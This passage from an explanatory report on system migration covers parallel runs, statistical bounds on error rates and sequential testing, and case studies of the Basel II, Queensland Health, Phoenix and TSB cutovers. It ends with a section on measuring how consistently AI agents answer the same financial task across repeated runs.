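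Coward also recommends testing a typical cycle, because one with many pay rises, bonuses or new starters could produce more errors. That makes sense for a first attempt, when the team is still learning how to compare results, but it is poor advice for the whole test, because the office most needs to find the errors that occur in unusual months. Coward acknowledges that a test limited to certain cycles can leave errors undiscovered.

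A few ordinary cycles can leave out several items on Oracle's checklist for its payroll customers, such as payments made outside the normal payday, reversed payments, one-off court-ordered deductions, leave accrual, quarterly reports and year-end processing. Three consecutive monthly cycles have only a 25% chance of including an event that happens in one particular month of the year. Irregular events are also easy to miss. An employer that receives an average of two one-off court orders a year has about a 61% chance of receiving none in three months.

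Some events also depend on what the new system did earlier. It can't reverse a payment it never calculated, so testing a reversal takes at least two cycles. If a union and an employer agree in June on a pay rise backdated to January, the new system needs five months of earlier pay to calculate the back pay, and a parallel run that began in April won't have all of it.

| Event | Will three ordinary monthly cycles include it? | Another way to test it |
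|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reports | Yes | Replay the last quarter |
| Annual pay rise | 25% chance | Replay the month it last happened |
| Year-end forms and the first payday of the new year | 25% chance for each year-end | Replay both months in order |
| Pay rise backdated six months | Unlikely | Replay the six months, then the correction |
| Contract that applies to two people | Only if their pay changes in a relevant way | Construct cases and calculate the pay by hand |
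| Next year's tax rates | No | Construct cases using the published rates |

Replay lets the office test the new system in July on last December's data. The office should replay the months in order, because the new system has to carry each employee's totals forward and reset them when the tax year ends. If the office replays December alone, with totals copied from the old system, it won't find out whether the new system can build up those totals itself.

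The team can construct cases for events that are missing from the records. It might invent an employee with two jobs who goes on parental leave in the week of the annual pay rise, then compare the new system's answer with a hand calculation. But these cases cover only what somebody has thought of. The office's log of past corrections and complaints is a good source of ideas because it records cases that have already gone wrong.

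Two or three live monthly cycles are a reasonable length for a payroll test that also includes a replayed year and a set of constructed cases. The live cycles then only have to test what replay can't, such as whether managers approve timesheets on time. Some risk remains at the first real year-end, when staff will be using unfamiliar screens against a deadline.

### The rule of three

Both systems should also run long enough to handle the number of cases needed to show that errors are rare. Suppose the new system gets a share *p* of cases wrong, and its errors are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

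We find the highest error rate still plausible after a clean test by setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p*. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 cases without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were that high or higher, a clean run of 3,000 would have at most a 5% chance.

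Observing one error raises the bound. The chance of seeing at most one error in *n* cases is approximately e⁻ⁿᵖ(1 + *np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 4.7.

| Errors found | 95% upper bound | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | About 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | About 6,300 |

A firm that requires 3,000 cases without an error will often reject a system that is good enough. If the true error rate is 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, the system has only a 22% chance of passing. Even at 1 in 10,000, the chance is only 74%. A test that allows up to two errors in 6,300 cases gives the same protection against a bad system, but requires about twice as many cases. A system with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass this test 97% of the time.

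The bound applies to the mix of cases in the test. If 3,000 payslips include nine for people on parental leave, and all nine are correct, the system could still be getting up to 28% of parental-leave payslips wrong. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because 3/*n* is too rough for so few cases.) A firm that needs a low error rate for a particular group must count that group separately. Constructed cases can add to a small group, but they don't count towards the bound because they aren't a random sample of real work.

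For payroll software, the variety of cases matters more than the number. A program that calculates one night shift correctly will calculate an identical one correctly every time, so the office learns very little about the calculations from the ten-thousandth ordinary payslip, though it may still find an error in someone's record. The number of cases matters more for clerks and AI agents, because they may get a case right one day and a similar one wrong the next.

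Correcting an error also restarts the count. If the team finds a fault at case 2,500 and changes the system, the first 2,500 results came from the old version. Rerunning those cases is still worthwhile, but they are weaker evidence about future work than 3,000 new cases, because the team has just adjusted the system to get them right.

### When cases are related

The rule of three assumes that cases are independent, and business records rarely are. If the new system holds the wrong pension code for one employee, that employee's payslip will be wrong in March, April and May. Three months of payslips for 1,000 people therefore provide less evidence than one month for 3,000 people.

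The equivalent number of independent cases is roughly the number of cases divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of cases in each group and *r* is the correlation between errors in the same group. If *r* is 0, the count stays the same. If *r* is 1, one error means the whole group is wrong, so each group counts as a single case.

In the payroll example, each employee is a group of three payslips. If *r* is 0.8, the divisor is 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6, and the 3,000 payslips are worth about 1,150 independent ones. If the office finds no errors, the upper bound is about 1 in 385 instead of 1 in 1,000. Adding more months would help only slowly, so the office would do better to include more employees.

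Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. Suppose a firm tests 3,000 invoices, 50 from each of 60 suppliers, and *r* is only 0.1. The divisor is 5.9, so the invoices provide as much evidence as about 510 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 1 in 170. A firm that collects its 3,000 invoices quickly by testing only its busiest suppliers therefore overestimates how much evidence it has.

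A test that finds no errors gives no data for estimating *r*. Errors found during an earlier replay may give a rough idea. Without such errors, the cautious choice is to count groups instead of cases, so that 60 suppliers count as 60 observations, however many cases they produce. The formula is only a guide here, because statisticians derived it for averages and not for very rare errors.

### Waiting for defaults

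A lender has to run the test for as long as it takes to collect enough accounts, plus the outcome window. Suppose 4% of the champion's borrowers default within 12 months, and the lender wants to know whether a challenger can reduce this to 3.5%. It gives the challenger 10% of new accounts. It accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists and wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (80% power).

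The number of challenger accounts needed is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*q*(1 − *q*) + *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*] / (*p* − *q*)²

where *p* is the champion's default rate, *q* is the challenger's, and *k* is the number of champion accounts for every challenger account. The 1.96 comes from the 5% chance of a false finding and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With *p* = 0.04, *q* = 0.035 and *k* = 9, the answer is about 11,900.

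If the lender opens 10,000 accounts a month, the challenger gets 1,000 of them, and collecting enough accounts for the test takes 12 months. The last borrowers then need another 12 months to repay or default, so the lender has its result after two years.

| Champion/challenger split | Challenger accounts | All accounts | Months to fill | Months to final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 11,200 | 224,800 | 22.5 | 34.5 |
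| 90/10 | 11,900 | 119,400 | 12 | 24 |
| 80/20 | 13,600 | 68,100 | 7 | 19 |
| 50/50 | 22,700 | 45,300 | 4.5 | 16.5 |

An even split is the fastest because the smaller group limits the precision of the comparison. But it exposes nearly twice as many customers to an unproven model as a 90/10 split does. Moving from 90/10 to 80/20 seems a better trade-off, since it shortens the total by five months and puts only 1,700 more accounts under the challenger. No split brings the total below 12 months.

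The size of the improvement affects how long the test must run even more than the split does. To detect a fall from 4% to 3%, a 90/10 test needs about 2,600 challenger accounts. To detect a fall from 4% to 3.75%, it needs about 50,700, which would take more than four years to collect. By then the economy, the applicants and probably both models would have changed, so the lender may be unable to measure so small a gain.

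A lender needs far fewer loans for the comparison if it leaves out those that both models would approve. In the earlier example, these were 5,200 of the 6,000 that each model approved. Suppose the default rate is 3.2% among borrowers both models approved, 9% among those only the champion approved, and 5.25% among those only the challenger approved. The overall default rates are again 4% for the champion and 3.5% for the challenger. But the lender now has to distinguish 9% from 5.25%, which takes only about 330 loans that the challenger alone would approve. With a 10% share, the challenger produces them in two and a half months. This works only if the lender gives the shared borrowers the same terms under either model. The lender still has to wait 12 months for the outcomes.

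The lender can also shorten the wait by using an earlier measure, such as how many borrowers are three payments behind after six months. It should first use old loans to check that groups with fewer borrowers behind at six months also had fewer defaults at 12 months. A model that merely delayed defaults would look good on the early measure.

### Why the first good result misleads

Someone will want to look at the results once the first borrowers reach 12 months. In the 90/10 test, that is after about 13 months, when the lender knows the outcomes for 1,000 challenger accounts and 9,000 champion accounts. With so few accounts, chance alone can easily move the difference in default rates by half a percentage point in either direction. The difference must reach about 1.2 points to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

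The true improvement in this example is 0.5 points, so if the lender stops at 13 months because the result is significant, it will believe the improvement is more than twice as large as it is. It may then promise its investors savings that it won't achieve.

Repeated checks also produce more false findings, because each one is another opportunity for a chance difference to appear significant. Suppose the two models are equally good and the lender checks after 15, 18, 21 and 24 months, using the usual 5% threshold each time. The lender has about a 13% chance of finding a significant difference in at least one check. With ten evenly spaced checks, the chance is about 19%.

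Sequential tests allow early looks by requiring stronger evidence at each one. The lender fixes the schedule in advance and divides the 5% risk of a false finding among the looks. Under the common O'Brien–Fleming design with four looks, the lender could stop at the first only if equally good models had less than about a 0.005% chance of producing a difference that large. The thresholds for the later looks are about 0.4%, 1.9% and 4.3%. A test that runs through all four looks needs only about 2% more accounts than one with a single look at the end. Other methods let a firm look as often as it likes, but they need more data to reach the same conclusion.

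Sequential testing helps a lender less than it helps a website, which learns within minutes whether a visitor has bought something. The lender has already opened every account in the test by the time the first outcomes arrive. Stopping early can save up to nine months of waiting, but it can't protect any borrower from a bad challenger. For that, the lender needs early warnings, such as missed first payments, and a rule for withdrawing the challenger if there are too many of them. It can apply this rule at any time without raising the risk of promoting a bad model, although it will sometimes discard a good one.

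A team can make the same mistake with error counts. Suppose it plans to test 3,000 cases, finds one error, and decides to continue to 4,750 because the table of bounds allows one error in that many cases. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 now has two ways to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. The team can avoid this by planning the extension from the start. If it passes a system only for having no errors in the first 3,500 cases, or one error in those and none in the next 1,700, the overall chance stays at 5%.

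### The parallel run that took American banks years

American regulators once set a minimum length for a parallel run, but the largest banks took far longer. The run concerned capital, the shareholders' money that a bank must have to absorb losses. Basel II, an international agreement, let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. The American version, called the advanced approaches, took effect on 1 April 2008 and was compulsory for banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure.

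Before using its own models to calculate how much capital it needed, a bank had to complete a satisfactory parallel run of at least four consecutive calendar quarters. The *Interagency Statement* (OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and Office of Thrift Supervision, 2008) explains the procedure. The bank first gave its supervisor a board-approved plan. During the run, the old rules still determined its required capital, and it reported the new calculation to its supervisor in confidence. By the end, it had to show that its systems worked and needed only minor changes.

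The four quarters were hard to achieve because they had to be consecutive. If the supervisor was dissatisfied at any point, that quarter might not count. A bank that failed in its third quarter would have to start again and could finish no earlier than the seventh. The bank had to satisfy its supervisor that it met every requirement for its data, models, controls and validation. The old and new figures did not have to agree, since the new method was supposed to give different answers.

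After the parallel run, the plan was to phase in the new models. A bank's requirement could fall no lower than 95% of what the old rules implied, then 90%, then 85%, with each floor lasting at least a year. Moving from the start of the parallel run to full use of the models would therefore take at least four years.

The regulators expected the banks that had to adopt the rule to begin the 95% stage by 1 April 2011, unless a supervisor allowed more time. The first group did not leave the parallel run until 2014, about six years after the rule took effect and three years after the April 2011 target. Wells Fargo followed in the second quarter of 2015 (Federal Reserve, 2015). Bank of America received approval on 3 September 2015 and began using its models for the fourth quarter (Federal Reserve, *Agencies approve Bank of America to begin using advanced approaches framework*, 2015). It was the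 last to get approval among the American banks that regulators class as globally important (American Banker, *Fed Approves B of A's Advanced Risk-Based Capital Model*).

Because the banks' reports were confidential, outsiders can only partly explain the delay. One cause was operational risk, the risk of losses from events such as fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. *Still no end in sight for US banks' parallel run*, a Risk.net article, described compliance with this part of the rules as "in limbo", with no clear way for banks to leave the run. The article appeared a month after the Federal Reserve had voted on Basel III, the next international agreement, so the banks were also trying to qualify under one set of rules while regulators were replacing it with another.

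The models were still changing too. When Bank of America announced its approval, its estimate of its main capital ratio, about 9.3%, included the effect of modifications to its internal models. The Federal Register's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2015) also corrected and clarified parts of the rule because of what the agencies had seen while reviewing the parallel runs. A long test can therefore help find faults in the standard as well as in the system, but each change to either gives the banks and their supervisors more to check.

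The parallel run could not have lasted long enough to show that the models set the right amount of capital. Basel II aimed to cover losses that a bank would exceed only about once in 1,000 years, and four quarters provide one annual result. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 independent years without a larger loss to confirm that target with 95% confidence. The four quarters tested whether a bank could run the process through a full year of reporting. Evidence that the amount of capital was right had to come from validation, older loss data and economic reasoning.

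The banks never fully switched to the new method either. After leaving the parallel run, they had to calculate capital with both their own models and a standardised method, and meet the stricter requirement. The OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026) says the largest banks still had to do both calculations in March 2026. It also announces a joint proposal by the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC to remove the advanced approaches and replace the two calculations with one.

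In mid-2026, the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, still required four consecutive quarters of parallel running. Michelle Bowman told Congress on 1 December that the Federal Reserve should finalise the new capital rules that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) gives the date of the vote as 10 December and describes a five-year transition in the proposal. If the final rules follow the proposal, they will remove both the compulsory parallel run and the models it was meant to test.

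## Deciding to switch, and keeping a way back

Cutover is the point at which the new system's results take effect in place of the old system's. People often have to decide whether to go ahead after months of delay, while the old system is getting harder to maintain. Under that pressure, they tend to find reasons to accept a poor result, so it is safer to agree on the conditions for cutover before anyone has seen the test results.

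### What to settle in advance

A payroll office with 10,000 employees might set these conditions before its final test runs.

| Subject | Condition for cutover |
|---|---|
| Differences | Staff have a tested explanation for every difference in the last two monthly runs |
| Critical errors | Neither run contains one |
| Open faults | Staff have enough time before payday to correct the affected pay by hand |
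| Training | The clerks have processed a full month's changes in the new system by the bank's deadline |
| Advice | Someone outside the project has checked the results and reports directly to the decision-maker |
| Fallback | Staff have rehearsed the return to the old system and know the last moment for using it |

A critical error is any type of error that the office has decided in advance is serious enough to block cutover, however rare. In payroll, this could mean leaving someone out of the pay run, paying the wrong bank account or paying someone twice. Like Birmingham's severe defects, these errors need their own condition, because a system that fails to pay ten people out of 10,000 can still match the old one on 99.9% of payslips.

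The office should add up the work that all open faults will cause, because each fault may look manageable on its own. Suppose the new system has 40 open faults, each affecting 25 people a month, and a clerk needs ten minutes to correct each person's pay. The corrections would take 167 hours a month, but eight clerks have only 120 hours between them in the two working days before payday.

Sometimes a condition turns out to be badly chosen, so there has to be a way to change it. The decision-maker should approve any change, and the project team should record a reason that would still make sense if the system had passed. For example, the team could change a condition because the test counted spelling mistakes as serious faults, but not because they would otherwise miss the launch date.

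The decision-maker needs the authority to delay and at least one adviser the project manager doesn't control. That adviser should also list the tests the team skipped, shortened or changed. Otherwise, the team could drop the hardest test and still truthfully report that the system passed every test.

### The last moment for going back

A fallback is a prepared and tested way to return to the old system after cutover. It gets harder to use each day because the old system no longer receives new information. If the office records 150 changes a day and each takes five minutes to enter, returning after ten working days means re-entering 1,500 changes, or 125 hours of work. The office can keep the old system up to date by entering every change in both systems after cutover, but then it keeps paying for double entry.

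At some point after the switch, returning to the old system becomes more dangerous than staying with the new one. The office should estimate when that point comes, record it, and decide who can order a return and what would justify one. Staff can check whether the estimate is realistic by rehearsing a return, in which they restore the old system, enter the changes it missed, produce a payroll and time the whole process.

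The last moment to switch back should also be late enough for serious faults to appear. A new payroll system has none of its own earlier pay to correct until its second run, so problems with back pay and late shift changes may not appear until then. If the fallback expires on the first payday, the office loses it before testing those features in service.

### Queensland Health, March 2010

Queensland Health, an Australian state health department, moved about 78,000 staff to a new payroll system on 14 March 2010. Over the next few pay runs, many received too much, too little or nothing. The old system, LATTICE, dated from 1997 and lost its supplier's support in 2008. In its last eight fortnightly cycles, staff had to rework about 20% of pays, according to the Queensland Audit Office's *Information systems governance and control* (2010). The pay rules could combine in some 24,000 ways.

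The project compared pay in the two systems, but the comparisons became less thorough as the launch approached. In July 2009 the team compared individual pay for 10% of employees, drawn from every type of staff. Two further exercises compared only average fortnightly totals. After the first stage of testing, the systems differed by A$1.2 million, even after adjustments. The second stage, in February 2010, showed a difference of only A$30,000, but it left out casual staff and overtime.

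The smaller figure was therefore weak evidence that the system had improved. Casual shifts and overtime are among the hardest things for a hospital payroll to calculate, and casual staff reported significant problems after the launch. Errors may also have cancelled out in the totals. The auditors also don't say which employees the A$1.2 million covered, so it could be about 0.6% of the full fortnightly payroll of A$210 million or nearly 6% of the pay of a 10% sample.

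The team changed the system many times after July 2009 and never compared individual pays again. SAP, which made the payroll software, recommended a full parallel pay run. The project board refused because of the size and complexity of the task. The Queensland Audit Office found that the board put no other check in its place.

User testing gave a much clearer warning. The Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry (2013) counted 2,422 defects over four phases. The last phase produced 1,007 of them, including 14 "showstoppers" and 805 "major" defects, a grade that covered incorrect pay results. The original plan required the team to resolve every defect in those two grades before the system could leave testing.

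The project passed by relaxing this standard. Staff downgraded some major defects, and in May 2009 the board agreed to disregard the existing defect categories and ask only what had to be fixed before launch. In December a contract change replaced the original condition with a weaker one, which required only that there be no showstoppers and a plan for managing everything else. The same change recorded that the system had passed. David Manfield, an expert witness, told the inquiry that regrading a defect can be acceptable if the team documents it and has a workaround, but that the defect must still be fixed eventually.

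The project also continued after failing a speed test. The test left out retrospective corrections, so the team set tighter limits to allow for them, eight hours for the Sunday run and six for the Monday run. In December 2008 the Sunday run took 8 hours 34 minutes and the Monday run took more than ten hours. A steering committee decided that the system had passed "half" the test and let the project continue. When the new payroll first had to process retrospective corrections, in April 2010, its overnight runs slowed down.

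In a report dated 27 January 2010, Brett Cowan, the test manager from an outside company, wrote that the department could either delay the launch to test the system fully or accept that it would find many more defects in service. The tests had covered about 60% of the ways staff would use the system. The testing company considered this good practice for user testing, which normally comes after more thorough technical tests. But with so many defects in the tested part, there was every reason to expect more in the other 40%.

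The project board had already agreed on 22 January to let the system leave testing. The board included executives from IBM, the main contractor, which was due another A$3.3 million once the state accepted the system. A later risk assessment recommended going ahead, though it warned that defects could build up from one pay run to the next until the payroll became unmanageable. Before the launch, the chair asked everyone in the room whether they were happy to go live, and nobody objected.

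The board launched the new system mainly because it feared that LATTICE, the old one, would collapse and leave everyone unpaid. Board members also cited the contract, exhausted staff, new pay agreements that LATTICE might not handle, and delay costs of A$1 million a month. The inquiry's commissioner, Richard Chesterman, accepted that LATTICE might be a high risk but concluded that the board should have deferred the launch. The board had not seriously examined other ways to keep LATTICE running.

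The first pay run, on 21 March, seemed successful. The second began on 4 April and was the first to include retrospective corrections. The rostering software slowed further, and records failed to pass correctly between it and the payroll software. The faults were still there in the third run.

The auditors found that the department had no contingency plan for the switch, including for employees who were paid incorrectly or not at all. The department replied that it had one and could have rolled back to LATTICE up to the first pay production. Both may be partly right, because a way to restore the old software is different from a plan for getting money to unpaid employees. But by the department's own account, the rollback option expired about two weeks before the new system had to process its first retrospective corrections.

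IBM argued that problems outside the system explained the pay errors. Chesterman agreed that these contributed but found that the system was also a material cause. The department had changed its payroll duties and how it received faxed rosters at the same time as it changed the software. Payroll staff, unfamiliar with the new screens, had one week instead of two to prepare the first pay. Comparing pay calculations would not have revealed all of this, so the conditions for cutover should also cover the staff and their workload.

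### Phoenix, February 2016

Canada's federal government moved 34 departments and agencies to its Phoenix pay system on 24 February 2016 and the other 67 on 21 April. The system was to pay about 290,000 employees. By June 2017, outstanding pay errors exceeded C$520 million, counting both overpayments and underpayments, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018).

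The project had begun removing functions four years earlier. In 2012 IBM estimated that Phoenix would cost C$274 million, but the approved budget was C$155 million. Instead of asking for more money, the three executives in charge removed or postponed more than 100 pay functions, including retroactive pay, and cut the planned gap between the two waves from seven months to two.

The auditors reviewed 111 of the 984 functions that the department had said Phoenix needed at launch. Thirty were missing. Of the other 81, 20% had failed their tests, and the department had not retested them. So roughly four in ten were missing or had failed. The department also never tested the system as a whole.

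A pilot would have tried Phoenix in one department while the old system continued to process that department's pay. The executives cancelled it in June 2015 because Phoenix had major defects and was unstable, and they could not reschedule the pilot without delaying the launch. The defects and instability were a strong reason to postpone the pilot and an even stronger one to postpone the launch.

The staff weren't ready either. The government had moved much of its pay work to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, where many of the pay advisers were new to the job. The department expected each adviser to handle 200 employees' files before Phoenix and 400 afterwards. In July 2015 they were managing about 150 each. The plan therefore required advisers who were already behind to become more than two and a half times as productive while learning a new system.

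The Treasury Board Secretariat, a central government agency, hired the consultancy Gartner to give independent advice in December 2015, after other departments raised concerns. Gartner reported on 11 February 2016, 13 days before launch. It warned that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time, and recommended starting with a few departments with simpler pay and running the old system in parallel. Following this advice would almost certainly have delayed the launch. The executives did not consider it before Phoenix went live.

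Another review had concluded that Phoenix was ready to launch on schedule, despite significant concerns that included the lack of detailed and tested contingency plans. But the review wasn't independent. The executives helped write the reviewers' questions and approved the list of interviewees, all of whom worked on the project.

On 18 February the executives told the department's deputy minister, its most senior official, that everything was ready. They did not mention the serious problems they knew about or Gartner's findings. The deputy minister had no other source of advice on the project, since the department's internal auditors had carried out none of the four Phoenix audits they had planned. Nobody documented the decision to launch.

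The contingency plan gave little protection. The department completed it less than two weeks before launch and never tested it. The plan dealt mainly with a complete breakdown, but Phoenix kept running and paid people wrongly. In all but one of the plan's scenarios, Phoenix would keep running while staff fixed the problem.

The two waves could have been a partial fallback, since two-thirds of the departments were still on the old system in March. The auditors later found that about 30% of employees had errors in their pay on 6 April, two weeks before the second wave. A seven-month gap would have given the department time to measure the errors and stop before the second wave. Canada's planned parallel pay runs for Dayforce would supply the comparison that Gartner recommended.

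### TSB, April 2018

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved most of its operations and customer data to a new computer platform over the weekend of 20–22 April 2018. It had been using the systems of Lloyds, its former owner. SABIS, a subsidiary of TSB's new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, built the new platform and would run it. Most of the risk was concentrated in that one weekend, although TSB later described the migration to a parliamentary committee as "phased" because it had moved cash machines, card payments and the mobile app earlier.

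According to TSB (2019), every customer account transferred accurately, to the penny. But online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and technical faults affected all 550 branches. Williams (2019) reported that the failure locked two million people out of their accounts.

The bank's board saw evidence from nine successful rehearsals and earlier transfers, and from a pilot with more than 1,600 employees. However, the pilot group was only about 0.03% of the size of the bank's customer base of 5.2 million, so the pilot couldn't show whether the platform would cope when everyone tried to log in.

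The missing test was a load test of the platform's two data centres together. Both were meant to serve customers at the same time, so that one could carry on if the other failed. TSB had planned the test, but in the weeks before the move its IT department accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one centre, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022). The department considered this a technical matter that posed no risk, so it did not document the decision or refer it to the bank's committees.

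After the move, differences in how the two centres were set up caused customers' online sessions to fail. The regulator said TSB had lost a chance to find some of the faults, but did not claim that the original test would have caught them all. TSB also had no separate place to test performance, so it used the live platform, which was already serving customers. Tech Monitor quotes the law firm Slaughter and May, which TSB's board hired to investigate, as finding that the need to protect those services limited what the bank could test.

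TSB's timetable left little time to respond to bad news. The bank had first aimed for November 2017, a date it later called "deliberately ambitious". It then announced a new target of early 2018 almost a month before its board approved the revised plan. On 10 April the board approved giving Lloyds formal notice that TSB would leave by moving to the new platform. The final test report arrived on 17 April. The next day, the board considered a 972-page memo on whether the bank was ready.

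The test report stated that the digital tests had not covered both data centres together, but a shorter memo on the tests omitted this. TSB also relied on a letter from SABIS expressing confidence in the platform. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that parts of the letter, and of the supplier statements it was based on, described intentions and expectations rather than completed work.

Once the data had moved that weekend, TSB could not realistically go back to Lloyds's systems, so it needed to be ready to repair the new platform quickly. But it had not rehearsed a major failure with SABIS and the outside suppliers who would have to fix one. Smaller incidents during the earlier transfers had given them some practice, but none resembled several services failing at once.

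Slaughter and May concluded that the platform was not ready for all of TSB's customers and that SABIS was not ready to run it. According to Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration report finds*, the firm found that the board had asked pertinent questions but missed some "common sense challenges". One such challenge might have been to ask which planned tests had not taken place.

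TSB's board disagreed with parts of the report. It said that the evidence it saw had indicated readiness, that outside experts had judged the project's governance appropriate, and that a key cause was the inconsistent set-up of data centres that should have been identical. Paul Pester, then chief executive, said the decision to test only one centre was "kept from me and the rest of the TSB board", according to Scottish Financial Review's *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report* (2019). This fairly defends the board on that point, but not the bank, whose own IT department had accepted the change.

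In December 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority fined TSB £29.75 million (*Final Notice*, 2022), and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it another £18.9 million. TSB (2022) apologised again to customers and said that it had since transformed its business.

A more gradual launch might have limited the harm. IBM, which TSB called in after the failure, described a similar project at another financial organisation. According to Computer Weekly, that organisation ran several trial migrations, reversed them and fixed the problems. It then opened the new platform to the project team, other staff and selected customers before the full launch. IBM (2018) described its document as very early hypotheses formed after three days' work, so the comparison illustrates a safer method but does not prove that TSB could have used it.

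### Missing evidence and ignored evidence

The three organisations made different mistakes, and more testing would not have corrected all of them.

| | Queensland Health | Phoenix | TSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important missing evidence | Recent comparisons of individual pays | A pilot and a test of the whole system | A load test of both data centres together |
| Strongest warning before launch | The outside testers' report | Gartner's report | A limitation noted in the final test report |
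| Who knew about it | The project's leaders | The executives in charge, but not the deputy minister | The IT department, but apparently not the board |
| Last moment to go back | The first pay production | None stated | The end of the data migration |
| Main argument against delay | The old system might collapse | The old system lacked money and staff | The bank wanted lower costs and more control |

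Queensland Health mainly failed to act on its evidence. A full parallel run would have given the board more precise information about wrong pay, but the board already knew of thousands of defects and had a written warning from its testers. People who had changed the pass mark for one test would probably not have respected it in another. They needed a rule that they could not change on their own, and an outsider with the authority to object.

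TSB's main failures were in gathering evidence and passing it on. A parallel run of its accounts would probably have looked excellent, because the balances were right. The bank needed to test whether customers could access those balances, and its board needed to know that this test had not taken place.

Phoenix combined both failures. The executives skipped the tests most likely to show whether the system worked, ignored the warnings they received, and withheld those warnings from the one person who might have stopped the launch. A parallel run would have exposed the missing retroactive pay. It would have revealed the staffing problem only if the advisers had handled real cases in Phoenix, but they were already struggling with their existing work.

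These judgements benefit from hindsight, because investigators knew which warnings had proved correct. Mal Grierson, who headed another Queensland department involved in the project, told the inquiry that a board member with the same information could reasonably have approved the launch. Risky launches that go well don't get public inquiries, so these three failures can't show how often a launch with similar defects would succeed. But in all three cases, people had identified an important weakness before launch, and a clear condition could have made someone deal with it.

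### When delay is also dangerous

Delay can be the worse choice, so a decision-maker has to compare the risks of both systems over the same period. In an invented example, a failed launch would cost A$200 million, and the chance of failure is 50% now or 20% after six more months of work. Delaying would cut the expected loss from A$100 million to A$40 million. At Queensland's figure of A$1 million a month, the delay would cost A$6 million, leaving a net benefit of A$54 million.

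If a collapse of the old system would also cost A$200 million, waiting is better unless the chance of a collapse within those six months is above 27%. The estimates may be rough, but writing them down forces people to say how likely a collapse is, not just how bad it would be.

Queensland Health had the strongest case against delay. LATTICE had no supplier support, and failing to pay 78,000 people would have caused enormous harm. But the government's own support team had kept LATTICE running since 2008 by allowing only critical changes. The team's manager told the Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry that they would have had to continue if the launch had slipped. Janette Jones, a senior payroll manager, thought LATTICE could probably have lasted another six months but feared that the real delay would be up to two years. Her fear was reasonable, and the board could have tested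 it by asking for a costed plan for each length of delay.

The department could also have made a collapse less harmful, for example by preparing to repeat the previous fortnight's payments if LATTICE failed. Many payments would have been slightly wrong, especially for casual staff, but most people would have had money for rent and food.

The Phoenix executives had a weaker case, because much of the danger came from their own plan. They warned other departments that there was not enough money or staff to keep the old system going. But the project was designed to replace about 1,200 pay advisers with 550 people, and its promised savings of C$70 million a year depended on those cuts. A six-month delay would have cost about C$35 million in lost savings, plus the expense of running the old system. The Auditor General of Canada estimated that the failure cost the federal government hundreds of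 millions of dollars.

TSB had the least reason to hurry. Lloyds's platform was stable, and the contract allowed TSB to use it until 2024. Staying longer would have postponed savings and left TSB dependent on a competitor, but neither problem was urgent.

Each organisation could have made delay safer long before the launch. Queensland Health could have looked for longer-term support for LATTICE, Canada could have kept its experienced pay advisers until Phoenix had worked for several months, and TSB could have waited for the final test results before giving notice to Lloyds. A project that budgets for an extra six months of the old system, including its staff and suppliers, can delay the launch if the test results are bad.

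## Comparing an AI agent with the process it would replace

Suppose a company gives an AI agent the same supplier invoice twice. The agent pays a £40 delivery charge the first time, but queries it with the supplier the second time. An ordinary parallel run doesn't allow for this, because it is designed for software, such as a payroll system, that gives only one answer per case. Before the company compares the agent with its staff, it has to find out how much the agent's answers to the same case vary.

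### How often an agent agrees with itself

A language model normally chooses each word partly at random. One different word early in a task can lead an agent to look up a different record and reach another conclusion. Engineers can set the model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it choose the most likely word each time, but some variation may remain. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) found in *LLM Output Drift* that, on financial tasks at temperature zero, two small models were consistent 100% of the time and a larger one only 12.5% of the time.

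Newer models are more consistent, but their decisions still vary between runs. In July 2026, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) gave agents 50 invented alerts about suspicious transactions and 50 invented faults in financial data, running each case three times. On average, 95.1% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and 94.2% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave the most common decision for their case. The chance that two runs of the same case agree is lower, roughly 90% for Terra and 88% for Sonnet 5, because when one run in three differs, two of the three possible pairs disagree.

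Agents varied by a similar amount or more when judging whether simulated investment returns were predictable. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), two runs on the same data disagreed 12%, 15% or 20% of the time, depending on the model. With a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, three runs all agreed on 45% of the samples that contained no real pattern and only 15% of those that contained a weak one.

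Average scores can hide this variation. *QuantEval* (2026) reports that three models' average scores on financial questions had a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point across three runs. But an agent could miscode 100 of 1,000 invoices in one run and a different 100 in the next. It would score 90% both times, even though 200 invoices were coded correctly in only one of the runs.

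To measure the variation, the company can take about 300 past cases, including many difficult ones, and run each three times from the same starting data. If the first run posts an invoice to the ledger, staff have to remove the entry before the second run, or the agent may reject the invoice as a duplicate.

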